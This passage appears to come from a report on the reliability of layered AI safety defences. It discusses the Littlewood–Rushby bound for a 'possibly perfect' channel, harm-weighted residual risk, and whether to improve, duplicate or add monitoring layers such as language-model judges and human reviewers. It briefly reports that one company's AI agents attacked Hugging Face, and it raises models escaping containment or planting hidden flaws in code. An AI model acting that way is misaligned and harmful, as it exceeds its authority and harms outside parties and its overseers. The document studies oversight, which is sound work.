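*Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) presents a case where multiplication is justified even though two systems may fail on the same inputs. One channel, A, is complex and sometimes fails. The other, B, is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning it would never fail in use. Littlewood and Rushby multiply A's failure rate by the probability that B isn't perfect.

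Suppose layer A has a miss rate of 26% and there is a 10% chance that layer B is imperfect. Whether B is perfect doesn't change from one failure to the next, so A missing a particular failure doesn't make B more likely to be imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst case, in which an imperfect B misses everything that A misses. The joint miss rate is therefore at most 26% × 10%, or 2.6%.

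The developer doesn't need to know how the two layers' difficulties are related, which is the hardest thing to measure. But perfection has to be a realistic possibility, and the developer needs evidence of how likely it is, perhaps from a mathematical proof or a very simple design. The doubts about the two layers also have to be unrelated. Littlewood and Rushby allow for shared doubts by adding a probability that both layers rest on the same mistake and are worthless. If this probability is 5%, the estimate rises from 2.6% to 7.5% (5% plus 95% of 2.6%).

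The argument doesn't help with a layer that has already missed something, because that layer is certainly imperfect and the bound goes back to 26%. Every language-model judge that Yang tested has missed something. The method suits containment better, where a developer might argue that a model physically can't reach the internet. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. But it introduced these measures after its own agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, which is a reason not to set the chance of imperfection too low. Even perfect isolation from the internet wouldn't stop a model from putting a hidden flaw in code that people later use elsewhere.

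An estimate of 2.6% also averages two very different outcomes. In nine cases out of ten nothing gets through, and in the tenth up to 26% does. A developer releasing one system will get one of these outcomes, not the average.

### From the number of failures to risk

All of these methods estimate the share of failures that remain, which can differ greatly from the share of risk. In their work on software faults, Littlewood and colleagues replace equal weights with the rate at which each fault makes the program fail. The same can be done with a weight wᵢ for each failure, equal to how often it occurs in use multiplied by the harm it does each time. The share of risk left after layers A and B is then:

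Σ wᵢ θA(i) θB(i) / Σ wᵢ

In the running example, 8 easy prompts and 1,458 hard ones get past three layers. Suppose users type each hard prompt a twentieth as often as each easy one. If the harm per use is the same, each easy prompt has a weight of 1 and each hard one a weight of 0.05. If a hard prompt does 200 times as much harm per use, its weight is 10.

| | Equal harm | Hard prompts 200 times as harmful |
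|---|---|---|
| Total risk before any layer | 8,100 | 28,000 |
| Total risk after three layers | 81 | 14,588 |
| Share of risk left | 1.0% | 52% |

The share left by count is 14.7% in both cases. Weighting doesn't remove the selection effect. With equal harm, one layer leaves 11.0% of the risk, so the naive product for three layers is 0.13%, about an eighth of the true value. In the second case, one layer leaves 67% of the risk, and the naive product of 30% for three layers is too low by a factor of 1.7.

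The weights can change once the layers are in place. Jackson and colleagues criticise current risk models for being static when attackers change tactics in response to defences. If each harmful use does equal harm, the three layers reduce 8,100 harmful uses a month to 81, leaving 1.0% of the risk. If just 5% of the blocked attempts come from people who keep trying until they find a hard prompt that works, another 401 uses get through and 6% of the risk remains. Weights measured before the layers existed are therefore more reliable for accidents than for deliberate misuse.

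### Improving, repeating or adding a layer

Suppose a developer has one layer from the running example and enough money for one change. The developer could improve the layer so that it misses 2% of easy failures instead of 10%, but just as many hard ones, run another copy of the layer, or have people review a random 40% of outputs. If, for simplicity, the reviewers recognise every failure they see, they miss 60% of easy and hard failures alike, because whether they see a failure doesn't depend on how hard it is.

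| Choice | Naive forecast of failures left | Failures left | Risk left, equal harm | Risk left, hard prompts 200 times as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 26.0% | 26.0% | 11.0% | 67% |
| Improve the layer | 19.6% | 19.6% | 3.1% | 65% |
| Repeat the layer | 6.8% | 17.0% | 2.0% | 58% |
| Add reviewers | 15.6% | 15.6% | 6.6% | 40% |

Adding the reviewers would leave fewer failures than repeating the layer, even though the reviewers miss 60% of failures when tested alone and the copy misses only 26%. Repeating the layer is the best choice by a wide margin under the naive forecast. That forecast is correct for the reviewers because their misses are independent of the first layer's.

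The right choice still depends on how harmful the hard prompts are. If they are rare and no more harmful than easy ones, repeating the layer leaves less than a third as much risk as using the reviewers. If they are 200 times as harmful, the reviewers are clearly better, and improving the layer barely reduces the risk.

Repeating the layer reduces failures more than adding reviewers does if the copy misses less than 60% of what the first run missed. A developer who doesn't know this conditional miss rate can estimate it from the THERP scale, where moderate dependence gives 37% and high dependence gives 63%, so the choice depends on judging which of those two levels applies. A small test on surviving failures can replace that judgement. With about 25 survivors, which takes around 100 original failures, the developer would tell 37% from 65% correctly about nine times in ten. Telling 60% from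 65% would take some 350 survivors, but a wrong choice in that case would leave only 1.4 percentage points more of the original failures.

The reviewers need the same test, because real reviewers would probably miss some of the harder failures. If they missed more than 65% of the surviving failures, repeating the layer would be better than using reviewers.

The best choice also changes as the stack grows. When hard prompts are no more harmful than easy ones, a second and a third copy of the layer each reduce the risk more than the reviewers would. After three copies, few easy failures remain, so the reviewers would reduce the risk more than a fourth copy, leaving 0.6% of the original risk instead of 0.8%.
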